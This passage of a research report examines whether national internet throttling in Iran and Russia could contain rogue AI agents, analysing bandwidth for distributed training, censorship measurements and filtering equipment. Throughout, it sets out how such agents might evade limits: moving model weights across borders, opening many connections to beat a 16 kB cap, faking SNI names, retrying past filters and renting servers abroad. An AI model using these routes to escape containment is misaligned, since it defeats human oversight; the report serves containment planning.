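Agents might also want to improve a model by pooling processors in several countries, which takes far more communication than running copies of a finished model. Ordinarily, each site holds a full copy of the model, uses its own data to calculate how every parameter should change, and sends those changes to the other sites after every step. For a model with 5 billion parameters, the changes come to 10 GB at 16 bits each. At one step a second, each site would have to send 80 Gbit/s.

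DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces this by letting each site take *H* steps alone before it shares anything. Site *m* then sends the difference between the parameters it started with and those it ended with:

Δ*ₘ* = θ(start) − θ*ₘ*(after *H* steps)

The sites average these differences, use the average to update the starting model, and begin the next round from the result. Total traffic falls by a factor of *H*. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different steps, so the traffic doesn't all come at once.

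*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that divides a model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at every step. For a model with 5 billion parameters, each exchange is about 420 MB, or 3.3 Gbit/s at one step a second. Sending each parameter's change in 4 bits instead of 16 would lower this to about 0.8 Gbit/s. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, 4 bits raised the prediction error by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32%. Even at 4 bits, the traffic is about 800 times what a 1 Mbit/s link can carry.

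Douillard and colleagues mainly improved how training copes with failures. Each site keeps training without waiting for the others, and a central program combines whatever updates have arrived. This matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. It might also help on an unreliable border link, although they simulated chip failures rather than a hostile filter. A site that has been disconnected for too long needs a fresh copy of the model from another site. For a model with 5 billion parameters, sending the weights alone would take 22 hours at 1 Mbit/s.

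Another group had already trained a much larger model over the ordinary internet, using a method that sends much less data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens in return for rewards, with an average of 17 contributing to each round. The model scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, an older model of similar size that Meta trained in a conventional data centre, so training over slow links still produced a usable model.

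The method, SparseLoCo, takes 30 steps between exchanges and then sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. It rounds each to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to show its position. According to *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), each site stores the changes it did not send and adds them to those of the next round, so small but persistent changes eventually get sent.

In each round, participants computed for 20 minutes and communicated for an average of 70 seconds, with download speeds of up to 500 Mbit/s and upload speeds of up to 110 Mbit/s. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) had earlier reported an average communication time of 12 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters.

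The compression settings give an estimate of how much each participant in *Covenant-72B* uploads per round:

72 billion × 64/4,096 × 14 bits ≈ 15.8 billion bits ≈ 2 GB

This doesn't quite fit the reported timing, since a 110 Mbit/s link carries just under 1 GB in 70 seconds. Either the updates were smaller or the links were faster than stated. If the updates are between 1 and 2 GB, uploading one at 1 Mbit/s takes between 2.2 and 4.4 hours, compared with 20 minutes of computing.

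Downloads would take longer, because each participant fetched the updates of up to 19 others. At 1 Mbit/s, that would take roughly 2 to 3.5 days per round. Agents could avoid most of this by combining the updates on each side of the border and compressing the result to the size of a single update, so that only one crossed in each direction per round. Even then, the processors would sit idle about 90% of the time. The number of tokens each participant processed per round suggests that the whole run needed about 5,500 rounds. These would take 81 days at the reported pace, or between 1.6 and 3 years with a 1 Mbit/s link between the two sides.

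The agents could exchange updates less often, but they would need about 400 training steps between exchanges, instead of 30, to spend as much time computing as sending a 2 GB update. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, used 100 steps, and Lidin and colleagues say that exchanging so rarely makes the model worse.

A limit of 1 Mbit/s would therefore make joint training across the border impractical for a model of this size, but only if it applied to the agents' combined outgoing traffic. At 10 Mbit/s, an exchange would take between 13 and 26 minutes, about as long as the computing, and ten connections at 1 Mbit/s each would be just as fast together. The limit would not slow training at sites within the country, if the agents could find the processors. Each participant in *Covenant-72B* was expected to supply at least eight NVIDIA B200s.

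## Iran's slowing of all international traffic, from 2011 to 2026

How long agents would wait for a message or a model file depends on how much a government slows traffic in practice. Iran has slowed its international traffic repeatedly since at least 2011. It can do this centrally because its internet providers must buy their foreign connections from state-controlled gateways.

### What volunteers' speed tests revealed

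After the disputed presidential election of June 2009, rumours spread that the Iranian government was slowing the internet until it was almost useless. In *Dimming the Internet*, Anderson (2013) tried to check such rumours from abroad with speed tests from Measurement Lab (M-Lab), a consortium that runs test servers in many countries. When a volunteer starts a test, an M-Lab server sends data over one new connection as fast as it can for ten seconds. The software records the speed, the share of packets lost and the round-trip time. Tests from Iran multiplied in 2010 after the file-sharing program µTorrent included the test. For January 2013, Anderson had 2,925 usable tests from 2,158 clients.

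He took the national median speed each day, counting only each client's fastest test. Discarding the slower tests made throttling harder to find. When the median fell outside the range predicted from earlier weeks, he checked whether the other measurements looked like throttling or an ordinary fault.

The two longest slowdowns lasted from 30 November 2011 to 15 August 2012, when the median download speed was down 77%, and from 4 October to 22 November 2012, when it was down 69%. Anderson also listed eight or nine shorter events, including a 56% drop over five days in early 2010 and single-day drops of 32% to 39% that year. He trusted these less, because a few unusual test results can distort a short series.

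Ordinary network overload explains the slowdowns poorly. Heavy use makes packets queue, which lengthens the round trip, but the average round-trip time did not rise along with the slowdowns. Packet loss did rise, to more than 30% in late November 2011 and about 10% in October 2012. A policer, which drops excess packets instead of queuing them, would produce this pattern. Damaged cables don't explain the slowdowns either. In October 2012 an attack on a gas pipeline also damaged one of Iran's internet routes through Turkey, but this affected speeds little compared with the slowdown already under way.

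Anderson expected a common speed cap to make providers look alike, since customers of fast and slow providers would hit the same limit. The variance between providers did fall, by 98% in the first long period and 82% in the second. But variance squares the differences, so slowing every provider by 77% would lower it by 95% (1 − 0.23²) even without a common cap. Slowing every provider by 69% would lower it by 90%, more than the 82% he observed in the second period. He also noted that the relative differences between providers remained large. Iran therefore probably didn't hold everyone to one speed.

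The results for individual networks are consistent with this. All 17 networks with enough tests lost more than 74% of their average speed in the two months after the first slowdown began. By August to October 2012, Sharif University of Technology was within 3% of its old speed, but 14 of the 17 were still down by about two thirds or more. The end date of 15 August therefore marks a change in the national trend, when most networks were still far from normal. Afranet, a commercial provider, also recovered much of its speed. By then its tests came mostly from addresses that seemed to belong to large companies, hosting firms and smaller providers, and none came from the home connections that Anderson had identified. One block of addresses, which appeared to serve commercial hosting and universities, got faster as soon as the slowdown began.

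A government trying to quiet protesters can exempt hosting firms and universities from a slowdown, but one trying to contain AI agents would have to slow those organizations' traffic first.

The method has several weaknesses. It relied on volunteers, so if people with the slowest connections gave up and stayed offline, the median would have looked better than it should. M-Lab counted anyone using a virtual private network (VPN), which carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, as a user in that server's country. The test would also miss throttling aimed only at VPNs or video. Anderson couldn't tell whether the gateways or the providers imposed the limit. Former staff of Iranian providers said that orders came by telephone or fax and that smaller firms delayed obeying them, but he treated these accounts as claims to test. Speed tests can't prove intent, but deliberate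 throttling is by far the most likely cause of the two long slowdowns, given how long they lasted and how unequally they affected networks.

The time an agent needs to transfer a file depends on the actual speed, so speeds matter more here than percentages. Anderson gave no unit for his medians on several protest dates, but his formula divides bits by a time that M-Lab's software records in microseconds, which gives Mbit/s. If that is right, the median fell from 250 kbit/s on 3 October 2012, during protests over the currency, to 90 kbit/s the next day. On 14 February 2012, around the anniversary of two opposition leaders' detention, it was 30 kbit/s. The average for the two months around that date was about 60 kbit/s, less than half the speed to which Russia later slowed Twitter.

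### People and bots in January 2026

A slow connection may affect programs differently from human users like M-Lab's volunteers. The closest thing to evidence on this comes from the days before Iran's full cutoff on 8 January 2026.

*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) combines local reports with public measurements. From 29 December 2025, people in Tehran and several provincial cities reported outages, severe slowdowns and failing VPNs. The disruption was worst around business districts, government offices and likely protest sites, while connections nearby kept working. In some areas fixed lines failed but mobile data still worked. Authorities apparently applied these measures at individual mobile masts and providers' local equipment, so they barely appeared in national totals.

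Cloudflare classifies the web requests it receives as likely human or likely automated, partly with a machine-learning model. Aceto and colleagues found that bots made up a growing share of Iran's traffic from 2 January, and that likely human traffic fell to about 35% of its reference maximum on 4 January. They infer that unreliable connections, possibly including throttled ones, frustrate people into giving up, while programs continue largely unaffected.

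This is plausible, since a program can keep retrying after a person would give up. But a rising share of bot requests doesn't show that bots were unaffected. Suppose people originally made 70 of every 100 requests and bots made 30. If human requests fell by 65% to 24.5 and bot requests halved to 15, the bots' share would still rise from 30% to 38%. It would rise as long as bot requests fell by less than 65%. Aceto and colleagues give only the share, so throttling could have cut bot traffic sharply and produced the same graph.

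People also go offline for reasons unrelated to the network. Aceto and colleagues point out that 2 January was a national holiday. The holiday doesn't explain why human traffic was lowest on 4 January, a Sunday and normally a working day in Iran, but protests and closed shops might. Others may have switched to VPNs that still worked, so Cloudflare would have counted their requests under another country.

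A more serious problem is that the bots may not have been slowed at all. If authorities slowed mobile masts and neighbourhood equipment, a program in a data centre would have kept its normal connection. Its steady traffic would then not be evidence that it copes well with a slow one.

Aceto and colleagues mention another sign that people were going offline. The share of traffic using QUIC, a newer way of carrying web pages that browsers often choose, shrank and lost its usual daily rhythm. But on 2 January the Open Observatory of Network Interference, which gathers tests from volunteers, reported trouble with QUIC on particular Iranian networks. Browsers fall back on an older method when QUIC fails, so filtering could have caused part of the drop even if everyone had stayed online.

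The finding is thus weak evidence about AI agents. Ordinary bots mostly do short, repetitive jobs such as fetching pages or checking whether a site is up, so a slow connection would hinder them much less than it would an agent that sends 400 kB to a model abroad at every step. A better test would count bot requests from the same home and mobile networks before and during a slowdown.

### The reopening of May 2026

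Iran imposed a second full cutoff on 28 February 2026 and began to lift it on 26 May. For several weeks before and after the reopening, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, probed one address in each of 4,417 Iranian address blocks, about twice a day, from servers in five cities. Before the reopening, around 2% of the addresses responded. On 26 May the share rose to about 10.5% within about 18 hours, and all five servers saw the change in roughly the same 430 blocks, which looks like the result of a single central decision. Many of the chosen addresses may never have had a machine that would answer, so the 10.5% figure doesn't mean that only a tenth of Iran came back online.

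Traffic recovered much more slowly than reachability, the number of addresses that respond. *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), by the Iran-focused digital rights project Filterwatch, contrasts reports that the network was back to 86% of its earlier level with traffic figures from Kentik, a network monitoring company. Filterwatch calls the 86% "network capacity", though figures of this kind usually measure reachability. Kentik put traffic early on 27 May at 39% of its level before 8 January. It reached 49% that evening, 53% the next morning and about 60% by 29 May.

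Filterwatch concludes that the authorities were running a "hybrid" shutdown, in which the country appeared online to outside monitors while hidden limits kept traffic low. It reports longer delays, unstable connections and tampering with the domain name system, and says traffic per device had fallen to its lowest level on record.

It gives no number for that record. If the 86% is a fair count of devices, traffic per device was low but rising quickly, from about 45% of normal on 27 May (39 divided by 86) to 70% by 29 May.

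Device counts were also unusually unreliable at the time. Censys, which scans the whole internet, was soon listing 3.34 million Iranian machines, 3.6 times as many as before the January shutdown. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that most of them didn't exist. About 89% showed only an empty reply on one port, and when the researchers probed that port they got identical 46-byte answers, even from addresses that no device can have. Equipment at Iran's international gateway was evidently generating the replies. On 31 May the Censys count was twice its old level. With traffic at 60% of normal, that count would give 30% of normal traffic per device, less than half the estimate based on the 86% figure.

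Behzad Akbari, who runs the state company that operates the main gateway, gave another explanation on 28 May, writing that traffic would take several days to recover after such a long disruption. The steady climb from 39% to 60% fits his account at least as well as it fits a fixed speed limit. Parts of the systems that deliver popular websites and phone notifications were also still not working, which would have lowered traffic even without a throttle.

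Slow recovery explains the trouble with UDP less well. UDP sends packets without checking that they arrive, and internet calls, many VPNs and QUIC depend on it. Iranian network specialists reported widespread disruption of UDP in the first 48 hours. Most routers forward UDP packets much as they forward any others, so a fault that affects only UDP suggests a filter. But the specialists also reported instability in TCP, which makes the evidence less clear. Some deliberate filtering probably continued after the reopening, but the traffic figures alone don't show how much of the shortfall came from throttling.

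Agents could manage without UDP more easily than people making video calls, because web-based message boards, requests to a model and most file downloads work over TCP. The specialists also reported problems with SSH, the usual tool for controlling a remote server. Those problems might hinder an agent that rents machines abroad more than the loss of UDP would.

### The network since June 2026

Complaints continued after traffic had partly recovered. In Habibinia's *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (2026), users said that speeds had dropped further by late June and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even through VPNs. Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026) republished messages sent to the broadcaster Iran International in August, in which people in several cities described connections so slow that even Google was difficult or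 impossible to open.

These complaints came from people who chose to write in and did not give measured speeds. Some also said that mobile masts stopped working after power cuts. The complaints show that service remained bad in many places, but not how much of this was deliberate.

In one of the August messages, the writer said that for about three days only customers of Internet Pro, a service that gives approved users largely unrestricted foreign access, had been able to connect to a VPN, at ten times the usual cost. In October, VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* reported a warning from the US organisation Freedom House that Iran now had a "two-tier" internet, with open access for a small group. An agent that could use one of the privileged lines would avoid most of the slowdown.

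The restrictions seem likely to last. According to Report.az's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026), the head of Iran's cyberspace centre said in November that the authorities would keep limiting access. He also said that domestic banking and messaging keep working when the foreign internet is cut. If so, any AI agent inside Iran with an account could still use both.

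### What agents could do at these speeds

In November 2026, Head Topics' *افزایش قیمت اینترنت مخابرات، مصوبه مجلس علیه دوتابعیتیها و بحران الکل تقلبی* listed home internet plans of 4, 8 and 16 Mbit/s from Iran's main telephone company. These are advertised speeds, and connections to foreign servers may be much slower. The table compares the slowest plan with the speeds of early 2012. Anderson analysed only downloads, so the row for calls to a model assumes that uploads were equally fast.

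| Task | 30 kbit/s (median on 14 February 2012) | 60 kbit/s (average for the two months around it) | 4 Mbit/s (advertised in November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message, 200 bytes | 0.05 seconds | 0.03 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Call to a model abroad, 400 kB | 1.8 minutes | 53 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Small model, 16 GB | 49 days | 25 days | 9 hours |
| Large model, 1 TB | 8.5 years | 4.2 years | 23 days |

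Even on the worst of these days, agents could have coordinated by text. The 1,200 agents in the July 2026 incident together wrote about 4 kbit/s, and one median Iranian connection could have carried several times that much. Agents that depended on a model abroad could have made about one call every two minutes. Agents could not realistically have moved a large model file over a single home line.

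But those speeds were low largely because Iranian connections were already slow. The median speed in 2010 and 2011 was mostly just under 200 kbit/s. A 77% cut makes any transfer take about 4.3 times as long. On a modern 100 Mbit/s line, it would leave 23 Mbit/s, enough to move the small model in about an hour and a half and the large one in four days. To match the speeds of February 2012, an operator would have to slow that line by more than 99.9%.

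On Iran's cheap home plans, the data allowance limits large file transfers more than the advertised speed does. The 4 Mbit/s plan in the company's example includes 21 GB a month, which is enough for the small model, but the large model would use up 48 months' allowance.

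## Russia's slowing of single services, from Twitter to Telegram

Iran slowed all its foreign traffic at once, whereas Russia has more often slowed a single service. Slowing one service disrupts residents less, and it could still hinder AI agents if they depended on a few services that a filter could recognise.

### Twitter in March 2021

On 10 March 2021 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, announced that it was slowing Twitter for failing to remove posts the regulator considered illegal. According to Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021), the regulator counted about 3,168 such tweets. Roskomnadzor said the slowdown would cover all mobile devices and half of desktop ones.

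Russian activists noticed the slowdown first, and one of them set up a website that compared the download speed of an image from Twitter with that of an image from elsewhere. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021) report in *Throttling Twitter* that by 19 May the site had recorded 34,016 measurements showing large slowdowns, from 401 Russian networks. People probably ran the test because Twitter already seemed slow, so these results show that the throttling was widespread but not what share of users it affected.

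To find out how the throttling worked, the researchers used eight connections inside Russia, seven of which were slow. They recorded the download of a 383 kB image from Twitter on the eighth, then replayed the recording between each Russian connection and a server at their university. Because Twitter's servers weren't involved in the replay, any slowdown had to come from equipment along the route reacting to the contents of the traffic. As a control, they replayed the same recording with every byte inverted.

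The original recording ran at 130 to 150 kbit/s in both directions. At 140 kbit/s, the image takes 22 seconds to transfer. The equipment dropped packets above the limit, so this was policing rather than shaping.

Twitter's name in the SNI field, the unencrypted label in a browser's first message, triggered the slowing. When the researchers scrambled everything except that message, the connection was still slow. They also tested the field with the names of the 100,000 most popular websites. Only t.co and twitter.com triggered throttling, while nearly 600 others triggered outright blocking.

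Xue and colleagues measured one connection at a time and reported no test of several at once. The equipment checked each connection separately to determine whether to slow it, so each probably had its own limit of 140 kbit/s, in which case a program could have transferred data faster by opening more connections. But the published tests don't rule out a single limit on a subscriber's combined traffic.

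To locate the equipment, the researchers used a counter that every packet carries. Each router lowers the counter by one and discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. The researchers sent the trigger with higher and higher starting values until the connection slowed down, which showed how far the trigger had to travel. On all seven connections, the equipment was within five steps of the user.

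Equipment near users has an advantage over equipment at the international gateway because it also handles domestic traffic. The researchers confirmed that it slowed a connection between two machines in Russia when the label named Twitter. Similar equipment could therefore slow the copying of model weights inside a country, which a limit at the border cannot do.

The limit on Twitter also had a large gap, because it slowed only connections opened from inside Russia. The researchers opened connections from abroad to 1,297 Russian servers and sent Twitter's name over them, and none slowed down. If a similar filter stood between an agent and its partner abroad, the partner could avoid the limit by opening the connection itself, as long as the agent's machine accepted incoming connections. Many rented servers do, but phones and home computers often can't because they share an internet address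 with other devices.

### Side effects and results

The first version of the rule slowed traffic to any domain whose name contained "t.co", including every name ending in "t.com", such as microsoft.com and reddit.com. Roskomnadzor corrected the rule after about a day. A similar rule for names ending in "twitter.com" lasted until 2 April and would have slowed the unrelated site throttletwitter.com.

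Some Russian government websites also went down. Rostelecom, the largest provider, blamed a fault in one of its data centres, but the digital rights group Access Now reported that technology companies and Russian civil society doubted this. One of the throttled domain names also delivered program code that Twitter's pages needed to work, although Roskomnadzor said it was slowing only sound, video and pictures.

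Xue and colleagues found several ways around the limit, including using a VPN and splitting the first message across several packets, which the equipment couldn't put back together. They thought only expert users would manage this, but AI agents that can break into a server and install software on it would probably find these methods easy.

The throttling still achieved its purpose. Twitter removed 91% of the posts in question, and on 17 May Roskomnadzor lifted the limit on fixed lines but kept it on mobile networks. Xue and colleagues regard this as proof that throttling works as censorship. It worked by pressuring a company that wanted to keep its Russian users. With rogue agents there is no such company to pressure, although a firm that hosts them or sells them access to a model might give in.

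### The boxes that providers must install

Russia slowed Twitter with new equipment. Until then, Russian providers had received a central list of banned sites and blocked them by whatever method they chose. A 2019 law requires them to install inspection boxes that the state supplies for free. Russians call these boxes TSPU, from the Russian initials for "technical means of countering threats". Roskomnadzor controls them directly, so it can change what they do across the country without asking the providers.

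Before the law passed, the regulator invited the three largest mobile operators to test such equipment, including by slowing YouTube, according to Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. Installing the equipment took time, which may explain why the Twitter slowdown affected only some users.

By 2022 the boxes were common. For *TSPU*, Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022) probed four million Russian addresses and found that more than a million, in 650 networks, were behind at least one box. For 70% of those, the box was at most two network hops away.

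However, the boxes were mostly installed on connections used by people rather than servers. The researchers' three home connections showed a great deal of filtering, while all the servers they had rented in Russian data centres showed little or none. An operator trying to contain AI agents would want more filtering in data centres than on home connections.

Coverage may have improved since. *Behind the curtain* (2026), by Mediazona, another independent Russian outlet, reports that every internet provider's network now has the boxes, and that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg have begun fining providers whose traffic bypasses them. In a typical case, a monitoring centre found that it could open YouTube through the provider and that the box had no record of the connection. These convictions are of internet providers, so they don't show whether servers in data centres are still mostly unfiltered.

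Even where a box is present, it sometimes lets forbidden requests through. In a 2022 study, Xue and colleagues sent 20,000 forbidden requests of each kind over home connections with three providers. On two of them, no more than 0.27% of any kind got through. On the third, up to 2.19% did, apparently because its traffic passed through only one box, while traffic on the other two passed through more than one. If each attempt has an independent 2.19% chance of getting through, a program that keeps retrying would need about 46 attempts on average. Few people would try that often, but a program could do it in minutes.

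According to Mediazona, a telecoms source told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the boxes also sometimes fail because they can't cope with the traffic, which makes blocked sites reachable for a while. The government plans to raise their capacity two and a half times by 2030, to 954 Tbit/s, at a cost of about $186 million.

### From slowing to blocking

Russia slowed Twitter again on 26 February 2022, two days after it invaded Ukraine. The new limit was 600 to 700 bytes per second, or about 5 kbit/s, according to the 2022 study. At that speed, the image that took 22 seconds in 2021 would have taken about ten minutes. For most people this amounts to a block, though a 200-byte text message would still get through in a third of a second. OONI's *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022), from the Open Observatory of Network Interference, found that providers had switched to blocking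 Twitter by 4 March.

YouTube's speed in Russia fell sharply from the summer of 2024. Officials blamed Google for neglecting its servers in the country, but Google denied being at fault. By early 2026 Russia was treating YouTube as a blocked site, and in February the authorities also removed it from the national copy of the domain name system. Mediazona judged that the removal made little practical difference, because users could switch to a foreign copy.

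WhatsApp and Telegram followed a similar path in stages:

| Date | WhatsApp | Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Roskomnadzor begins blocking voice calls | Roskomnadzor begins blocking voice calls |
| October 2025 | Full restriction in southern regions | Full restriction in southern regions |
| Late November 2025 | Throttling nationwide | |
| January 2026 | | Users report slow downloads |
| 10 February 2026 | | Roskomnadzor confirms further restrictions |
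| 20 March 2026 | | Many networks begin blocking |
| 10 April 2026 | | 95% of OONI tests show signs of blocking |

Roskomnadzor at first denied that it was slowing Telegram, according to *Roskomnadzor Tightens Restrictions on Telegram as Users Report Disruptions* (Tubridy, 2026). Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026) reports that users in those weeks complained mainly about pictures and videos that loaded slowly and about connections that timed out. Text probably suffered less because it needs far less data.

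The later switch to blocking is easier to see in measurements. In OONI tests from 547 Russian networks, failures rose a little around 15 March, jumped on 20 March and stayed high, though some networks still showed no block (Xynou, *Russia blocked Telegram*, 2026). Also using OONI data, www1.ru (2026) reported that Telegram's availability had dropped from 94% to 19% in less than two weeks, and that WhatsApp's was about 10%. The 95% in the table comes from Meduza's *Telegram blocking rate in Russia reaches 95%* (2026).

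These percentages count tests, and a successful test is little indication of speed. In mid-March, about a month after Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was restricting Telegram, 94% of the tests still succeeded. Xue and colleagues had warned in 2021 that projects of this kind look for blocking and are poorly equipped to detect throttling. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) described Telegram as blocked on 12 March, eight days before the jump in failed tests, perhaps because a slow enough service is effectively blocked for its users.

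Russia had tried to block Telegram in 2018 but failed because the company kept moving to new addresses at large cloud providers. Roskomnadzor blocked millions of those addresses, and many unrelated services with them, before it gave up. The new boxes can also recognise Telegram by the pattern of its traffic, so they don't have to keep up with every change of address. This works well against an app that tens of millions of people use in the same form. But agents could send messages as ordinary encrypted web requests, which have no such obvious pattern.

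### Whether people left

Slowing a service works as censorship only if people stop using it or the company gives in. The figures on Telegram's users are mixed.

Telegram had more than 94 million users in Russia in the first quarter of 2026, only about 1.5% fewer than in the previous quarter, according to data from the audience measurement company Mediascope cited in *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) by the Polish research centre OSW. Blocking became widespread on 20 March, so this figure mostly covers the months of slowing and suggests that slowing alone drove few people away.

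Views of Telegram channels fell much more. In the second half of March, pro-government channels lost about 40% of their views and opposition channels lost 17%, according to data from the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*. OSW attributes the difference to wider VPN use among opposition readers, and estimates that at least 40% of Russians now use a VPN. Views can fall more than user numbers because someone who opens the app once still counts as a user but may read much less than before.

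Rival apps gained few users by comparison. BiP, KakaoTalk and WeChat together grew 60% in March, adding roughly 1.2 million users to reach about 3.3 million. That increase is little more than 1% of Telegram's audience, and many of the new users probably kept Telegram as well.

Max, the messaging app that the government promotes, has over 107 million registrations, but these don't show that 107 million people left Telegram. Schools and officials have pressed people to install Max, and OSW says that users limit what they do there because they expect surveillance. Some officials have bought a separate phone just for Max, according to Mediazona.

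People had a strong reason to stay on Telegram, since their contacts and channels were there and would not all move at once. A group of agents that share the same instructions could agree on another service in a single message, so the Russian figures probably overstate how long agents would keep using a slow one.

### The 16-kilobyte cap

In June 2025 Russian networks began using a different kind of limit, which cut connections off after a fixed amount of data and applied to whole hosting companies instead of single websites.

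The best account comes from Cloudflare, one of the targets. Tremante and Starzak (2025) report in *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* that from 9 June, users in Russia could load only the first 16 kB of any file on a site that Cloudflare protects. Cloudflare confirmed the interference on at least five providers, including Rostelecom and the largest mobile operators. It affected old and new versions of HTTP, the web's main protocol, including the version that runs over QUIC.

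The evidence is indirect but consistent. Cloudflare's data centres recorded heavy packet loss, and browsers reported more connections that ended too early. Many broke off within the first ten packets or so, about the number needed to carry 16 kB. The problem affected connections from Russia even when they went to servers in other countries, so the cause was probably inside the Russian providers' networks.

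Mediazona's *The 16‑kilobyte curtain* (2025) reports that half of all Russian traffic to Cloudflare was lost at the peak, between 13 and 15 June. It also reports similar limits on Hetzner and DigitalOcean, hosting companies where many Russians rent servers to run private VPNs. Roskomnadzor gave no explanation, but the likely purpose was to disrupt those VPNs without having to find each one, and to push Russian businesses towards domestic hosting.

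There is less evidence about how the cap developed after that. In March 2026 Xynou mentioned reports from others, not results from OONI's own tests, that providers were interrupting downloads after about 16 to 20 kB.

Tremante and Starzak describe the cap in one place as 16 kB per file and in another, citing public reports, as 16 kB per connection. They also describe it mainly as a limit on what a website sends to its visitor, so uploads may not count. Both points are unclear from the accounts, and both matter for AI agents. If uploads didn't count, an agent could still send a 400 kB request to a model abroad and receive a short answer.

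Suppose the cap applies to each connection and counts data in both directions. A text message of 200 bytes fits easily, and so does a call that sends only 1.4 kB of new text. A 400 kB call needs 25 connections, and because a model's server won't normally accept a request in pieces, the agent would need another machine abroad to put them together. Moving 1 TB takes about 62 million connections:

10¹² bytes / 16,000 bytes ≈ 62.5 million

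The number rises to about 80 million if the few kilobytes that set up each encrypted connection also count.

A program can reduce the effect of this limit by opening new connections quickly. With a round trip of 0.1 seconds, setting up a connection and fetching 16 kB takes about 0.4 seconds. A program that opened one connection after another would average 320 kbit/s, more than twice the speed of a single throttled Twitter connection. The table compares the three limits, assuming the same round trip and only one connection open at a time.

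| Task | Twitter limit of 2021 (140 kbit/s) | Twitter limit of 2022 (about 650 bytes per second) | 16 kB cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message, 200 bytes | 0.01 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Call to a model abroad, 400 kB | 23 seconds | 10 minutes | 10 seconds, through another machine |
| Small model, 16 GB | 10.6 days | 285 days | 4.6 days |
| Large model, 1 TB | 1.8 years | 49 years | 9.5 months |

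With 100 connections open at once, the small model would take a little over an hour to transfer and the large one about three days. The cap therefore hinders people much more than programs. A modern web page breaks after 16 kB and the reader can't fix it, but most file servers will send any part of a file on request, so a program can download the file in pieces.

An operator could spot such a transfer, because it would open about 250 connections every second for days. A limit on how many connections one subscriber may open would slow it down considerably. But ordinary web pages also open many connections, so a very strict limit would interfere with normal browsing.

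### What targeting by name could do to agents

A filter that looks for a service's name works best when the service can't or won't change that name. Twitter needed twitter.com because its users knew that name. Agents that rent a server can give it any name or put a false one in the SNI field. Russia also blocks addresses and traffic patterns, which makes evasion harder, but someone still has to identify each new server or pattern first.

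Experience with VPNs suggests how such a contest might go. When Roskomnadzor moved against VLESS, a common way of disguising VPN traffic, in late 2025, most VPN companies sent their customers new settings and kept operating. But ACF, the anti-corruption organisation founded by Alexei Navalny, found that Russian censors usually catch up with a method once it becomes uniform and widely used. A thousand copies of one agent, all using the same trick, might therefore be easier to catch than as many people using different ones.

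Agents also depend on some services they can't move. Companies that sell access to strong models, cryptocurrency exchanges, and sites that distribute model weights all have well-known names and addresses. Slowing a model provider to the 2022 Twitter speed would add about ten minutes to every large call. Agents could avoid the delay by sending the call through a server in a third country, but they would have to rent the server and keep it off the lists.

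Limits on whole hosting companies would be more useful against agents than slowing any single service, because a rule that covers all of Hetzner's or DigitalOcean's addresses also applies to a server that an agent has only just rented there. To get around the rule, agents would have to find smaller hosts, break into machines elsewhere or move data in small pieces.

Slowing Cloudflare also does much more harm. Mediazona estimates that up to a fifth of the internet uses Cloudflare, and Russian businesses that lose its protection become easier to attack. OSW cites a survey by Russia's main business association in which 85% of companies called the effects of the country's internet restrictions "critical" or "significant". The survey also covered other measures, such as mobile shutdowns that leave only allowlisted services working.

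Charging by volume would avoid the need to recognise agents. In March 2026 the government told mobile operators to charge extra for more than 15 GB of international traffic a month, to discourage VPNs. The charge depends only on total international traffic, so a new name or a false label would not avoid it. Transferring one copy of a 16 GB model across the border would just exceed the allowance, and a 1 TB model would use more than 66 times the allowance. However, an agent with money could pay the charge, and the order covered only mobile connections.

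## Iran's protocol filter, full cutoff and allowlist, June 2025 to May 2026

Russia slows single services, which works only where a filter can recognise the service. Between June 2025 and May 2026, Iran instead set rules for nearly all of its foreign traffic, using a protocol filter, a full cutoff and an allowlist. It applied them mostly at one state-run gateway and to the same population, so that year is the closest thing to a side-by-side comparison of the three measures. The comparison is rough because the changes coincided with war or mass protests, when people use the internet differently even without restrictions.

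### The domestic network and the shutdown of 2019

Iran can do without foreign traffic more easily than most countries because its domestic network, the National Information Network, can keep banks, government systems and approved services running when the foreign links are down. New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* describes how a state council created in 2011 promoted domestic data centres, search engines and messaging apps to replace foreign ones.

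Madory recalls mapping this network from inside in 2012 with Anderson, who also ran the speed-test study, and finding that it used private addresses, which networks abroad cannot reach (*From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, 2026). An agent on a machine with only a private address could exchange data with other Iranian machines, but no one abroad could open a connection to it.

In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, Iran cut itself off from the global internet mainly by withdrawing route announcements, according to Aceto and colleagues. The method varied between providers, and the domestic network and a little foreign access kept working. Aceto and colleagues put the shutdown at about six days, New Lines Magazine at seven and Madory at almost two weeks, perhaps because they count the recovery differently.

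Withdrawing a route cuts off everyone who relies on it. In June 2025 and in both shutdowns of 2026, Iran left nearly all its IPv4 routes in place and dropped packets at the gateway instead. Madory explains that this lets the authorities give full access to chosen users while denying it to everyone else.

### What passed in June 2025

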